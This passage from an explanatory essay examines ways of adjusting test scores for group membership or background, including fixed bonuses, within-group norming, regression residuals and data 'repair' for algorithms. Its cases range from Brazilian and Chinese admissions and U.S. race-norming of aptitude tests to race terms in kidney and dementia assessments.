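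Some evidence supported Unicamp's choice of 30 points. An internal study had found that students from public high schools did better in their degree courses than students from private ones, and concluded that the university could accept public school students with somewhat lower exam scores. Their better performance is what one would expect if the exam understated their ability, and the opposite of what Friedman and colleagues found for the SAT at Ivy-Plus colleges. The exam has a standard deviation of 100 points, so the bonus was 0.3 standard deviations. Estevan and colleagues show that it aligned the peaks of the two groups' score distributions, which is close to the "equal averages" row of the table.

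### Who gains a place and who loses one

If the cutoff stays at 1250 and each group has 1,000 applicants, a bonus of 100 points would raise the number admitted from 178 to 265. Most colleges have a fixed number of places, so to keep the class at 178, the college would have to raise the cutoff to about 1282.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 100, same number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score needed in A | 1250 | 1282 |
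| Raw score needed in B | 1250 | 1182 |
| Admitted from A | 159 | 113 |
| Admitted from B | 19 | 65 |

The bonus replaces 46 A applicants who scored between 1250 and 1282 with 46 B applicants whose raw scores were between 1182 and 1250. Nobody else's result changes. The 19 strongest B applicants would have got in anyway, and those who scored below 1182, who may well include the people with the worst schooling, are still rejected. Jo is still rejected because her adjusted score of 1260, though above the old cutoff, is below the new one.

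Estevan and colleagues had every applicant's marks for Unicamp's 2005 exam, so they removed the bonus from the scores and reran the first round of admissions. They found that 268 applicants had gained a place because of the bonus and 268 others had lost one, which changed who received 9.1 percent of the 2,934 places. Of the 692 people admitted with a bonus in that round, 61 percent would have got in without it.

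The 268 applicants who lost a place came from more advantaged homes than the 268 who gained one. Of those who lost a place, 53 percent had a mother with a university degree, compared with 25 percent of those who gained one. About 55 percent of those who lost a place had a father in a middle-to-top or top occupation, compared with 23 percent of those who gained one. Yet the two groups' scores on the national school-leaving exam did not differ significantly, which makes it hard to argue that the university gave up much academic strength, at least among applicants so near the cutoff.

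Surprisingly, some minority applicants lost out. Black, mixed-race and indigenous applicants got 10 points on top of the 30 if they came from public schools, but nothing if they came from private ones. The admission rate of those from private schools fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to that of white applicants from private schools, which is a lot when only about one applicant in ten gets in.

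A place may benefit the student who gains it more than its loss harms another student. Barahona, Dobbin and Otero studied Brazilian universities that reserve seats for disadvantaged groups instead of adding points. Students who only just got in through the policy were more likely to attend college, and four years later they were enrolled on better courses. They found no effect on students who only just lost out, perhaps because those students had good alternatives. For larger changes, however, their model implies that the targeted group gains about as much income as the other group loses.

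### Whether applicants respond to the bonus

A common worry is that applicants who expect a bonus will study less, or that those without one will give up. Theory does not settle the question, because the predicted effect depends on how strong the applicant is. In the model that Estevan and colleagues use, a bonus leads weaker applicants to study harder, because they now have a realistic chance of a place, and stronger ones to study less. Among applicants without a bonus, theweaker ones study less and the stronger ones study harder.

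The timing at Unicamp allowed a fairly clean test of whether the bonus changed how hard applicants worked. The university published the applicants' manual explaining the bonus on 27 August 2004, two days before the national school-leaving exam, so the bonus could hardly have affected results on that exam. Applicants then had about three months before the first phase of Unicamp's own exam and four and a half before the second. If the bonus changed their effort, public-school applicants should have done better or worse on the second phase than private-school applicants with similar national exam scores and backgrounds.

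They did neither. The estimated changes were close to zero, both overall and for applicants near the cutoff, although public-school applicants in the lowest quarter of national exam scores improved somewhat. Because both groups could have changed by the same amount, the researchers also compared them with people who sat the exam only for practice, and again found no significant difference. A simple forecast from the previous year's scores, which assumed that nobody changed their behaviour, had predicted 247 changed results, close to the actual 268.

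This is good evidence about a few months of cramming for a very competitive exam, but weaker evidence about whether a permanent bonus would change how children work over years of school or which school their parents choose.

Applicants to Unicamp apply to a particular course, and for most courses the university considers those who ranked the course first before anyone else, so aiming too high is risky. Estevan, Gall and Morin (2025), in *On the road to social mobility*, found that the bonus led public-school applicants to choose more selective courses, such as medicine and engineering, compared with private-school applicants. The link between parents' income and the selectivity of the chosen course weakened by nearly a fifth. In their model, this shift in applications raises the cutoffs of the most selective courses, so the bonus helps applicants to those courses less than its size suggests.

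### The edge of the group

A fixed bonus creates a jump in adjusted scores at the boundary of the group. Two applicants with the same raw score and nearly the same circumstances can end up b points apart because only one of them counts as a member.

China has made heavy use of such bonuses in its national college entrance exam, the *gaokao*. Sixth Tone (2018) dates them to the 1950s, when they were meant for students from working-class and rural families. After the government revived the exam in 1977, it gave points to some ethnic minorities. Cui (2015) reported in China Daily that in the poorer south of Xinjiang, the government had raised the bonus that year from 10 points to 50 for students from 11 ethnic groups who took the exam in Mandarin, while Han Chinese students from the same area got 10. Elsewhere in Xinjiang, according to The Diplomat's *Problematic Privilege in Xinjiang* (2017),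 students with two minority parents qualified for 50 points and those with one qualified for 10.

In 2019 the region reversed the order, giving 20 points to students with one Han parent and 15 to those with two minority parents. Observers quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2019) saw this as part of a drive to assimilate minorities. The change is hard to explain as a correction for disadvantage, since nothing suggests that children of mixed marriages had become the worse-off group.

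A jump in points at the eligibility boundary also gives people a reason to cross it. In 2009 He Chuanyang got the highest arts score in Chongqing and won a place at Peking University, which withdrew it after someone reported that he had falsely claimed to belong to a minority. His father had lied about his ethnicity to get him the bonus. Zhao (2024) notes in *Additional points policy gets tougher* that the son would have come top without it. Applicants to Unicamp reported their own race, and Estevan and colleagues warn that the extra 10 points may have led some to change their answer. The main bonus was harder to claim falsely because it required three years at a public high school.

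Chinese provinces have since cut the bonuses and narrowed the groups that qualify. An education expert whom Zhao interviewed said that a 2018 case in Guizhou helped prompt the changes. Minority students with 20-point bonuses had overtaken the three top arts scorers, all Han, who nearly missed out on Peking University as a result. By 2024 minority students could receive at most 10 points, and bonuses of 5 or 3 were more common. Fujian halved its bonus to 5 points in 2021, restricted it to remote villages, mountains and islands, and planned to end it with the 2026 exam. Inner Mongolia planned to keep 5 points after 2026 in only 36 of its 103 counties. Chongqing's 10 points now require three years of residence and schooling in a minority area.

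Officials said that schools had become more equal across regions. If the points were making up for worse schooling, they should shrink as schools improve, and it makes sense to give them to a student from a remote village but not to one from a good city school. South China Morning Post's *From Xinjiang to Ningxia, China's ethnic groups face end to affirmative action* (2020) was more critical, describing the cuts as the end of a protection for minorities. A researcher who described the cuts to the newspaper asked to remain anonymous because the issue was so sensitive.

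### The same points for everyone inside

A fixed bonus gives everyone in the group the same number of points, whatever their circumstances. This was the main objection to Michigan's index in *Gratz v. Bollinger*. An applicant with 100 points was guaranteed admission, so the 20 points given to minority applicants were a fifth of what they needed. The Supreme Court accepted that a university could consider race to have a diverse student body. It objected that Michigan gave the points automatically, without considering what each applicant would contribute, and that they were decisive for almost every minority applicant who met the minimum standard. The majority wrote that an applicant whose artistic talent rivalled Picasso's would have received at most 5 points for it.

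In dissent, Justice David Souter replied that race was one weighted factor among many. Applicants of any race could get 20 points for athletic ability or for attending a disadvantaged school, and Michigan residents got 10. He was right about the arithmetic, and an applicant without the minority bonus could certainly outscore one who had it. But the university conceded that it admitted virtually every qualified minority applicant, so the majority's description of the effect is hard to dispute.

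On the same day, the Court upheld the university's law school admissions policy, which considered race case by case and awarded no fixed number of points for it. That distinction governed American admissions until 2023, when the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions more generally.

Fixed points for race returned briefly in medicine. When Covid treatments were scarce in the winter of 2021–22, Minnesota and Utah ranked patients by scores meant to predict severe illness. Both states gave 2 points to patients who were Hispanic or not white. Utah gave only 1 point for congestive heart failure. Both dropped the race points in January 2022, after a conservative legal group threatened to sue.

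The case for these points, unlike most cases for an admissions bonus, rested on accuracy. The score was meant to estimate a patient's risk, and Covid had put members of minority groups in hospital at higher rates. If race still predicted severe illness after accounting for age and diagnoses, leaving it out would have made the score less accurate. But the points had the same weakness that the Court had found at Michigan. The extra risk presumably came from factors such as crowded housing, exposure at work and undiagnosed disease, yet a minority patient with none of these got the same 2 points as one with all of them.

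### Points that nobody added

The best-known estimates of admissions preferences in points come from research by Espenshade and colleagues on three private universities. In 2005 Espenshade and Chung estimated that black applicants had an advantage over white applicants equivalent to 230 SAT points. The advantage was 185 points for Hispanic applicants, 200 for recruited athletes and 160 for the children of alumni. Asian applicants had a disadvantage equivalent to 50 points.

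These numbers come from a statistical model of past decisions. In a simple version,

log odds of admission = constant + β × SAT score + γ × group membership + other recorded characteristics

Here β is the increase in the log odds for each additional SAT point, and γ is the increase for belonging to the group. The equivalent number of points is γ/β, the SAT increase that would have improved an applicant's chances as much as membership did. If black applicants had 5.5 times the odds and this was equivalent to 230 points, each extra 100 points must have roughly doubled the odds, since 5.5^(100/230) ≈ 2.1. The figures for athletes (4 times the odds, 200 points) and alumni children (3 times the odds, 160 points) also imply that 100 points roughly doubled the odds.

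Admissions officers at these universities may never have written 230 on a file or thought in SAT points at all. The figure is a ratio, so it rises when a college gives the SAT less weight, even if its preference for the group stays the same. If 100 points had multiplied the odds by only 1.45, the same preference would have come out as 460 points. Michigan's index gave the SAT so little weight that the bonus for race had no SAT equivalent, because a perfect score earned 12 points and the bonus was 20.

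The model also includes only what the researchers could see. If essays, recommendations or interviews differed on average between groups with the same recorded characteristics, the model counts their effect as part of the preference. The 50-point disadvantage for Asian applicants could reflect discrimination or differences in parts of the file missing from the data, and the estimate alone cannot separate the two. Later work by Espenshade and Alexandria Walton Radford, with a different sample and model, put the advantage for black applicants at 310 points and the disadvantage for Asian applicants at 140.

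People sometimes compare the average scores of admitted students instead, and call the gap a bonus. This is a worse measure because the averages can differ even when there is no bonus. In the running example with no bonus and a single cutoff of 1250, the admitted A students average about 1329 and the admitted B students about 1294. The 35-point gap arises because fewer B applicants score far above the cutoff.

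## Ranking people against others in their own group

A fixed bonus leaves B's scores less spread out than A's. Within-group norming removes that difference too, by comparing people only with members of their own group. The selector works out what share of the group scored lower than the applicant, which gives a percentile. The selector then replaces the raw score with the score at the same percentile in a reference group. If F_A and F_B give the share of each group below a given score, then for a member of B

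adjusted score = F_A⁻¹(F_B(raw score))

where F_A⁻¹ converts a percentile back into a score in A. In the running example both groups follow bell curves, so two people at the same percentile are the same number of standard deviations from their own group's mean. The rule becomes

adjusted score = 1100 + (150/120) × (raw score − 1000) = 1100 + 1.25 × (raw score − 1000)

| Raw score in B | Percentile in B | Adjusted score | Points added |
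|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 16th | 950 | 70 |
| 1000 | 50th | 1100 | 100 |
| 1120 | 84th | 1250 | 130 |
| 1160 (Jo) | 91st | 1300 | 140 |
| 1180 | 93rd | 1325 | 145 |

Stronger applicants in B gain more points because the rule stretches B's scores to match A's wider spread. After norming, the two groups pass at the same rate at every cutoff, including 15.9 percent at 1250. If the college has only 178 places for 1,000 applicants from each group, the cutoff rises to about 1302 and each group gets 89 places, compared with 113 and 65 under a 100-point bonus. Jo, with an adjusted score of 1300, narrowly misses a place.

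### What equal ranks assume

A college that only wants equal admission rates can norm scores within each group without assuming anything about the groups. If it also claims that the adjusted scores are more accurate, it has to assume that the target, such as ability or potential, has the same distribution in both groups, which Friedler and colleagues call the "we're all equal" assumption. Only then does someone at the 91st percentile of B have as much ability or potential as someone at the 91st percentile of A. For that claim to hold, the test must also rank people equally reliably within each group.

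Norming can lead to large errors when part of the gap is real. If the test understates B's ability by 40 points, the other 60 points of the gap are real. Under norming, the college then admits a B applicant with a raw score of 1120 and a predicted ability of 1040 + 0.9 × 120 = 1148, but rejects an A applicant with a raw score of 1249 and a predicted ability of 1234.

### Rank as a measure of effort

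In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* (2023), the economist John Roemer gives a reason to compare ranks even when the raw scores are accurate. He considers people competing for some advantage, such as income or a university place, and groups them into "types" whose circumstances are about the same. Circumstances are the things beyond people's control that affect how they do, including their parents' income, their race and their sex. Roemer attributes differences in results within a type to effort, apart from luck, so he treats someone at the 60th percentile of their type's results as also being at the 60th percentile of its effort.

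Roemer compares Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th percentile of their own type, so Roemer counts their efforts as equal, even though Jack may have studied for many more hours. Hours are the wrong measure because the normal amount of studying in a type depends on its circumstances, which none of its members chose.

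For a college that wants to reward effort, the assumption that A and B have equal distributions becomes true by definition, because effort is measured in percentiles, which run evenly from 0 to 100 in every type. Poor later grades could not refute it, though they could refute a claim about readiness. But Roemer adds an empirical condition, that the comparison makes sense only if we have a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made it harder to study.

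Roemer mainly wants to use types to decide who gets resources. In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer (2009) proposes making the distribution of results as equal as possible across types while leaving the inequality within each type. Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, describes one application in which American boys whose better-educated parent had less than eight years of schooling would get $5,360 in school funding, while those with a parent who had been to college would get $1,110. Spending like this could change what the boys can do before they apply for a job or university, whereas norming a score at eighteen only changes how a college interprets it.

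An applicant's adjusted score depends heavily on how the types are defined. Suppose half of B's applicants went to poor schools and average 940, and the other half went to good schools and average 1060, with a standard deviation of 104 in each half. B as a whole still has a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 120. If the college treats B as one type, every applicant in B with a raw score of 1160 gets an adjusted score of 1300. If it treats the halves as separate types, Jo, who went to a poor school, gets 1417, while an applicant with the same raw score from a good school gets 1244 and falls below the cutoff of 1250.

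Roemer accepts that when types are too coarse, people get credit for effort when they actually had better circumstances, and he recommends including as many circumstances as the data allow. Sweden's population register supports more than a thousand types, but a college has far fewer people to work with. One of Roemer's examples uses sex, race, rural or urban upbringing, four levels of parental income and four levels of IQ, which makes 128 types. If a college split 1,000 applicants into 128 types, each type would have about eight members, and overtaking one of them would move an applicant up about 12 percentiles.

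The list also includes IQ. If a college counts IQ as a circumstance, it gives applicants no credit for it, but leaving IQ out means counting talent as effort. Most colleges would probably dislike both results.

Age also complicates the use of within-group ranks in admissions. Roemer thinks children below some age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for what they do, so everything they did before then counts as a circumstance. An SAT score at 17 depends heavily on what a student learned before 16, so by this standard a rank within a broad type such as B mostly reflects circumstances the college did not measure. Roemer proposes compensating children early, and continuing to compensate adults if large differences remain.

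Jenkins objects to comparing effort both between types and within them. A pupil in a poor town and one at a top private school may both rank near the bottom of their types. The private-school pupil may be idle, while the pupil in the poor town may be unusually sensitive to how bleak her prospects look and give up when classmates in the same circumstances carry on. Her low rank would then partly reflect her temperament. Another of Jenkins's examples compares two steelworkers of the same type. One likes company and resists constant pressure to smoke, but still has a couple of cigarettes a night. The other goes straight home and never feels the pressure. The second smokes less, so he ranks higher for effort even though he made none.

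Jenkins also reports an objection from the philosopher Mathias Risse that a person's rank depends on what the other members of the type do, which the person cannot control either. Roemer concedes this but replies that people can still control where they end up within the range reasonably open to their type.

I think Jenkins is right that rank does not isolate effort. Roemer's general defence is that social science aims to be approximately right. That is a good answer when a government divides school funds between large groups, because errors about individuals partly cancel out. It is weaker when a college uses an applicant's rank to decide whether to admit them.

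Even a perfect measure of effort would leave open how much to reward it. Roemer (2012) says in *On Several Approaches to Equality of Opportunity* that we do not know the ethically correct rewards. Roemer also limits where the theory applies. Medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit in admissions, but licensing examinations for surgeons should measure merit alone, because patients bear the consequences immediately.

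### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The largest American experiment with within-group norming was in employment, where the selector wants to know how well someone will do a job now. The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, had a set of twelve tests, the General Aptitude Test Battery, that state job offices could use to choose which applicants to send to employers. Gottfredson, an opponent of the practice, recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994) that by 1980 the service had concluded the tests could predict performance in almost any job. But it feared that employers would avoid them. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half of one, and employers whose tests screened out minorities at higher rates risked being sued.

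From 1981, the service converted scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Job offices then referred people in order of percentile. The service knew this gave up some of the productivity gains from using raw scores. But the method still picked the highest scorers in each group, and Gottfredson agrees that no other way of getting equal referral rates harms prediction less.

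Employers saw only the percentile. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report, gives the example of a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327, who both had a reported score of 70. An employer could easily conclude that they had done equally well on the test or would do equally well in the job. The percentiles also compared applicants with people already working in the jobs the service had studied, not with other applicants, and the committee behind the report doubted that those workers were representative.

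A federal appeals court was fairly tolerant of this kind of adjustment in *Bushey v. New York State Civil Service Commission* (1984). In January 1982, New York State gave 275 candidates, 32 of them minorities, an exam for promotion to prison captain. A quarter of the minority candidates passed, compared with half of the others. The state then graded minority candidates on a separate curve, with its mean set equal to everyone else's. Eight more of them passed, which doubled their pass rate to 50 percent, and nobody was removed from the list of passing candidates. But the highest-scoring minority candidate moved to the top of the list, and white candidates who had moved down it sued. The court held that a large gap in pass rates was enough to let an employer act voluntarily, without first proving that the exam was faulty. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the adjustment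 had unnecessarily harmed the other candidates.

The Justice Department threatened to sue the Employment Service over its aptitude tests for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agreed to stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

The committee found that the tests did not underpredict Black workers' performance and, if anything, slightly overpredicted it. It still supported adjusting the scores, because of who is harmed when a test predicts badly. One of its examples was a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters. The committee used arbitrary cutoffs to divide them into good and poor workers, and into those who passed and those who failed the test. The last column shows Gottfredson's simulation of what would happen if the Black carpenters' scores rose by about one standard deviation.

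| | White | Black | Black, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 60 | 8 | 14 |
| Good workers who fail | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who pass | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who fail | 11 | 24 | 12 |

Before any adjustment, half of the good Black carpenters fail the test, compared with 15 percent of the good white carpenters. By that measure, the test is unfair to Black workers. But 38 percent of the Black carpenters who pass do poor work, compared with 13 percent of the white carpenters. By that measure, the test seems to favor Black workers.

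Both results come from the weak link between the test and the job. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores in standard deviations, and r the correlation between test scores and job performance. If a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, the gap in average performance is only r × m. Workers who perform equally well then differ on the test by, on average,

m − r × (r × m) = m × (1 − r²)

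The committee estimated r at about 0.3. If m is 1, the groups differ on average by 0.3 standard deviations in job performance, but workers from the two groups who perform equally well differ on average by 0.91 standard deviations on the test. The committee proposed adding 0.91 standard deviations to minority scores. In practice this would have been almost the same as within-group norming, which adds the full 1.0, and the committee slightly preferred norming because it was simpler.

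Gottfredson argues that the committee underestimated r, but even with r at 0.5 the adjustment would remove 75 percent of the gap. Her other objections are more damaging. Low scorers of every race suffer from the test's errors, but only Black and Hispanic applicants would get an adjustment. Job offices refer the highest scorers first, so the adjustment would mainly benefit the strongest minority applicants rather than the good workers with low scores whom the committee wanted to help. In her carpenter example, six more good Black workers pass because of the adjustment, but so do twelve more poor ones, and 55 percent of the Black carpenters who pass are poor workers.

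According to the National Academies chapter itself, a test can satisfy both standards of fairness only if it predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ. Otherwise, a selector has to choose which errors matter more. The committee thought that a test's errors should not do the most harm to people already burdened by discrimination. That is a reasonable moral view, but as Gottfredson argues, the committee was wrong to call it "scientific grounds" for changing scores.

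By Gottfredson's account, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, used the committee's reasoning to threaten several large companies with lawsuits unless they normed their tests by race. Similar language appeared in the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When the public noticed race norming, the sponsors of the next bill were already denying that it would create quotas, and they accepted a ban on the practice. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out both within-group norming and fixed bonuses for these groups in hiring, but it does not cover college admissions.

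### Repairing data for an algorithm

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), the computer scientists Feldman, Friedler and colleagues later proposed the same operation for data used in machine learning. They wanted to change a dataset so that no algorithm using it could select one group at less than four fifths of another's rate. Their method, which they call "repair", replaces each person's value with the value at the same percentile of a distribution midway between the groups, so both groups' values change. In their invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both get 625.

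In the running example, the repaired scores have a mean of 1050 and a standard deviation of 135. Jo's 1160 and an A applicant's 1300 both become 1230. If the college also moves its cutoff from 1250 to 1185, it admits the same people as it would by norming B against A.

The method works by hiding group membership. Suppose someone who sees only the college's original decisions guesses that everyone who passed is from A and everyone who failed is from B. The guess is wrong for 84.1 percent of A and 1.9 percent of B. The average of the two error rates, 43 percent, beats the 50 percent of a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues prove that a dataset allows a violation of the four-fifths rule exactly when someone can guess group membership from it with an average error of at most

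1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the selector accepts. In the example this comes to 49.8 percent. After a full repair of a single score, nobody can do better than 50 percent. With several variables the guarantee is weaker, because Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, and the relationships between variables may still give the group away.

A selector can also move everyone only part of the way:

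partly repaired score = (1 − λ) × raw score + λ × fully repaired score

With λ = 0.5, Jo would get 1195 and the A applicant 1265. Adjusting only partway limits the loss of accuracy. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy by giving each outcome equal weight, so random guessing scores 50 percent. When they repaired census data by gender to predict who earned more than $50,000, accuracy fell only from about 74 to 72 percent. When they repaired German credit records by age, it fell from about 72 percent to 50, no better than guessing. These figures treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If past decisions were biased, some of the drop comes from no longer reproducing that bias.

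Repair is legally vulnerable when it uses race or sex. If the data include an employment test, repairing them changes scores on the basis of group membership, which the 1991 Act forbids. Feldman and colleagues also point to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that a city discriminated against firefighters who had done well on a promotion test when it threw out the test because of its racial impact. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. That weakened one motive for repairing data, but it did not repeal the statute, so employees can still sue over such effects. The ban on adjusting scores also remains in place. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a selector could group people by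 something other than race, such as the high school they attended.

### Top-percent admissions

A 1997 Texas law guaranteed students in the top tenth of each high-school class a place at the state's public universities, including the University of Texas at Austin. From 2001 to 2011, California offered a similar advantage at its state university to the top 4 percent of each school's graduates. Like norming, these plans rank students within a group, but the group is a school and the ranking uses grades rather than a test. Neither plan mentions race, and each state adopted its plan after it could no longer use racial preferences in admissions.

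Plans that admit the top tenth of each school change who gets in only because schools have different mixes of students. If every school had the same mix, the top tenth of each school would be nearly the same people as the top tenth of the state. The plans also do nothing for a poor student in the middle of the class at an excellent school, and they give a well-off student at a weak school a reason to stay there. They are a concrete example of Risse's objection to Roemer, since a student can lose a guaranteed place because two stronger students moved into the district.

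The economist Zachary Bleemer compared Californian applicants just above the 4 percent line with those just below it. Among barely eligible applicants from schools that offered few opportunities, the policy led more than a tenth to attend a selective University of California campus instead of a less selective public college. These students' SAT scores were, on average, at the 12th percentile of their new classmates. Yet Bleemer estimates that attending the more selective campus raised their chance of finishing a degree within five years by 30 percentage points, and their early-career pay by up to $25,000 a year. This is good evidence that people with low scores and high ranks can have potential that a college can still develop, although it does not show that they caught up with their classmates.

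Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein studied both the students in Texas who gained access to the Austin campus and those who lost it. Students who gained access were more likely to attend college and to graduate, and there was some evidence that they later earned more. Students who lost access were no less likely to attend college or graduate, and did not earn less. As with the reserved seats in Brazil, the displaced students probably had good alternatives.

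### When group norms harm the disadvantaged group

Norming raises the scores of a lower-scoring group, which helps its members only if the benefit goes to people with high scores. Suppose a programme gives extra help to everyone with an adjusted score below 950. A member of group A with a raw score of 900 qualifies, but a member of group B with the same raw score does not, because norming raises it to 975.

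The National Football League agreed to a settlement of about $1 billion for retired American football players with brain injuries. Doctors assessing dementia claims compared players' results on cognitive tests with norms for people of the same race. The norms for Black people were lower, so a Black player had to score worse than a white player to count as impaired. Two former players, Najeh Davenport and Kevin Henry, sued in 2020. The league said in June 2021 that it would stop using the norms, and a judge approved the change in March 2022. By August 2022, more than 300 Black players with previously failed claims had qualified for money or treatment.

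The norms had a rationale, because doctors needed to estimate how much a player had declined and usually had no test from before the injuries. If Black players had worse schooling on average, some of them would have scored lower even when healthy, and doctors using a single standard could mistake this for dementia. But the norms used race in place of each player's own education, so a Black player who had gone to excellent schools could decline a long way before falling below the norm for his group. This is the same problem of coarse types as in admissions, except that here the errors hurt the disadvantaged group.

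Kidney medicine used a multiplier instead of percentiles. Doctors use a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and the older formulas also included race. The race term raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 to 21 percent (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*). Patients not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. With a 16 percent increase, a Black patient's estimate without the race term had to fall to about 17 before the official figure reached 20. Black patients with failing kidneys therefore started waiting later than other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex.

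Durham (2025) reports that two kidney organisations recommended a formula without race in 2021, and that the United Network for Organ Sharing barred transplant hospitals from using the old one in July 2022. The change did not restore time that people had already lost, so from January 2023 transplant programmes had to review their lists and request credit for Black candidates who would have qualified sooner. The rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the national transplant system, require a programme to document the candidate's results both with and without the race term (OPTN, 2025). The credit corrects for each candidate's own lost time, so a Black candidate who lost no time receives no credit.

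Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the credit's effects among 181,314 kidney candidates (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, 21,119 Black patients had moved up the waiting list. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, and Lapid reports no significant change in the rate for other patients. The gain is modest, partly because the credit helps only people who are already on a list. ConsultantLive reports that transplant rates are now declining and that barriers to kidney care remain.

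The credit is still in force. The network updated its requirements in June 2025, effective that September, and programmes must still check new candidates and request any time they are owed. The United Network for Organ Sharing also faces a proposed class action over the delays. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the organisation has asked to leave the case, arguing that its policy was "silent" about how hospitals calculated the scores.

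More medical specialties are giving up race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Durham found in 2025 that a common lung test still assumed a different normal capacity for Black patients, which made it harder for them to get on the transplant list.

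## Comparing a score with what the person's background predicts

Instead of sorting people into two groups, a selector can describe each person's circumstances in more detail. It takes the records of many students and fits a regression, an equation that predicts a score from facts such as family income and parental education:

predicted score = constant + b₁ × income + b₂ × parental education + ...

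credit = actual score − predicted score

Statisticians call this difference the residual. A student who scores 1150 when the prediction is 950 gets a credit of 200 points. A student from a richer home who also scores 1150, as predicted, gets no credit.

If group membership is the only variable used in the prediction, the method ranks applicants in the same order as a fixed bonus. In the running example, the prediction is 1100 for A and 1000 for B, which is equivalent to a 100-point bonus for B. Jo's credit is 1160 − 1000 = 160, the same as an A applicant who scored 1260.

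With more variables, the credit depends on which ones the selector includes. Suppose 950 is the average score of students with this applicant's family income and parental education. Half of them went to weak schools and half to good ones, and 40 percent belong to group B.

| Variables in the regression | Predicted score | Credit for a score of 1150 |
|---|---|---|
| Income and parental education | 950 | 200 |
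| The same plus school, if the applicant's was weak | 910 | 240 |
| The same plus school, if it was good | 990 | 160 |
| Income, parental education and race, if the applicant is in B | 920 | 230 |
| Income, parental education and race, if in A | 970 | 180 |

Adding a variable shifts credit from some students to others without changing the total. If the college rewards credits of 200 or more, this applicant's reward can depend on whether someone decided to include race. Once race is in the regression, the credits average zero within every racial group, whatever caused the gaps in scores between groups.

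### The Strivers project

In 1999 ETS, which ran the SAT under contract to the College Board, was studying an index of this kind. Manzo (1999) reported in *SAT Officials at Odds On 'Strivers' Research Project* that the researchers used 14 factors, including race or ethnicity, parents' education and occupations, and the location and quality of the school. A "Striver" was a student who scored between 1000 and 1190 and beat the average for students from similar backgrounds by at least 200 points. Students whose backgrounds predicted a score above 990 therefore could not qualify.

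ETS planned one version with race and one without, according to *ETS Creating Demographic Index for SAT* (Hoff, 1999). White students that year averaged 1055 and Black students 856, a gap of 199 points, almost exactly the margin a Striver needed. A lawyer for white applicants suing the University of Michigan called the version with race "race norming dressed up in new clothes". He had a point about the averages, since that version would have removed the whole gap between racial groups. The version without race would have removed only the part associated with income, schooling and the other factors.

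ETS had started the project on its own initiative, and the College Board turned against it within weeks. In early September, the board's executive director, Wayne Camara, praised the project as a way to find strengths that the SAT does not measure. By the end of the month, he objected to "blanket assumptions" about students' backgrounds. The board's new president, Gaston Caperton, promised to try to block any such product and said it made excuses for low expectations and was "a little insulting". ETS replied that there was no product. By mid-October, Salon (1999) called the programme "disavowed".

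The public objections were about what the index would imply about students and the SAT, not how well it predicted anything. The index would also have been awkward for ETS, a company selling a common yardstick. A critic of the SAT told Manzo that the yardstick now seemed to be "made of elastic".

### Colorado's two indices

The University of Colorado at Boulder put the idea into practice. It expected voters to ban racial preferences in 2008, so it began testing a replacement based on social class, and it continued after voters rejected the ban. *Considering Class* (Gaertner and Hart, 2013) describes the two measures the university built from a national study that had followed high school students since 2002.

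The Overachievement Index is a residual: an applicant's actual result minus the result predicted from their background. Separate regressions predict high-school grades, SAT score and ACT score from parental education, income, number of dependents, native language, single-parent status and four facts about the school. One example is Sandra, the only child of a single mother who attended some college and earns between $35,000 and $60,000. At her school, 40 percent of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The SAT regression predicts a score of 888 for her, and she scored 1170, so her index is 282. The university called an index of 151 or more "high" overachievement and 273 or more "extraordinary".

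Small differences in circumstances can move an applicant across these lines. Single-parent status lowers the prediction by 39 points, so if Sandra had two parents at home and everything else were the same, her index would be 243, which is only "high". Some coefficients are also odd. Each extra student per teacher raises the predicted score by 3.8 points, so an applicant from a school with 25 students per teacher gets 38 points less credit than one from a school with 15. Crowded classes presumably do not improve SAT scores, but the regression only measures which circumstances go with high scores, whether or not they are advantages.

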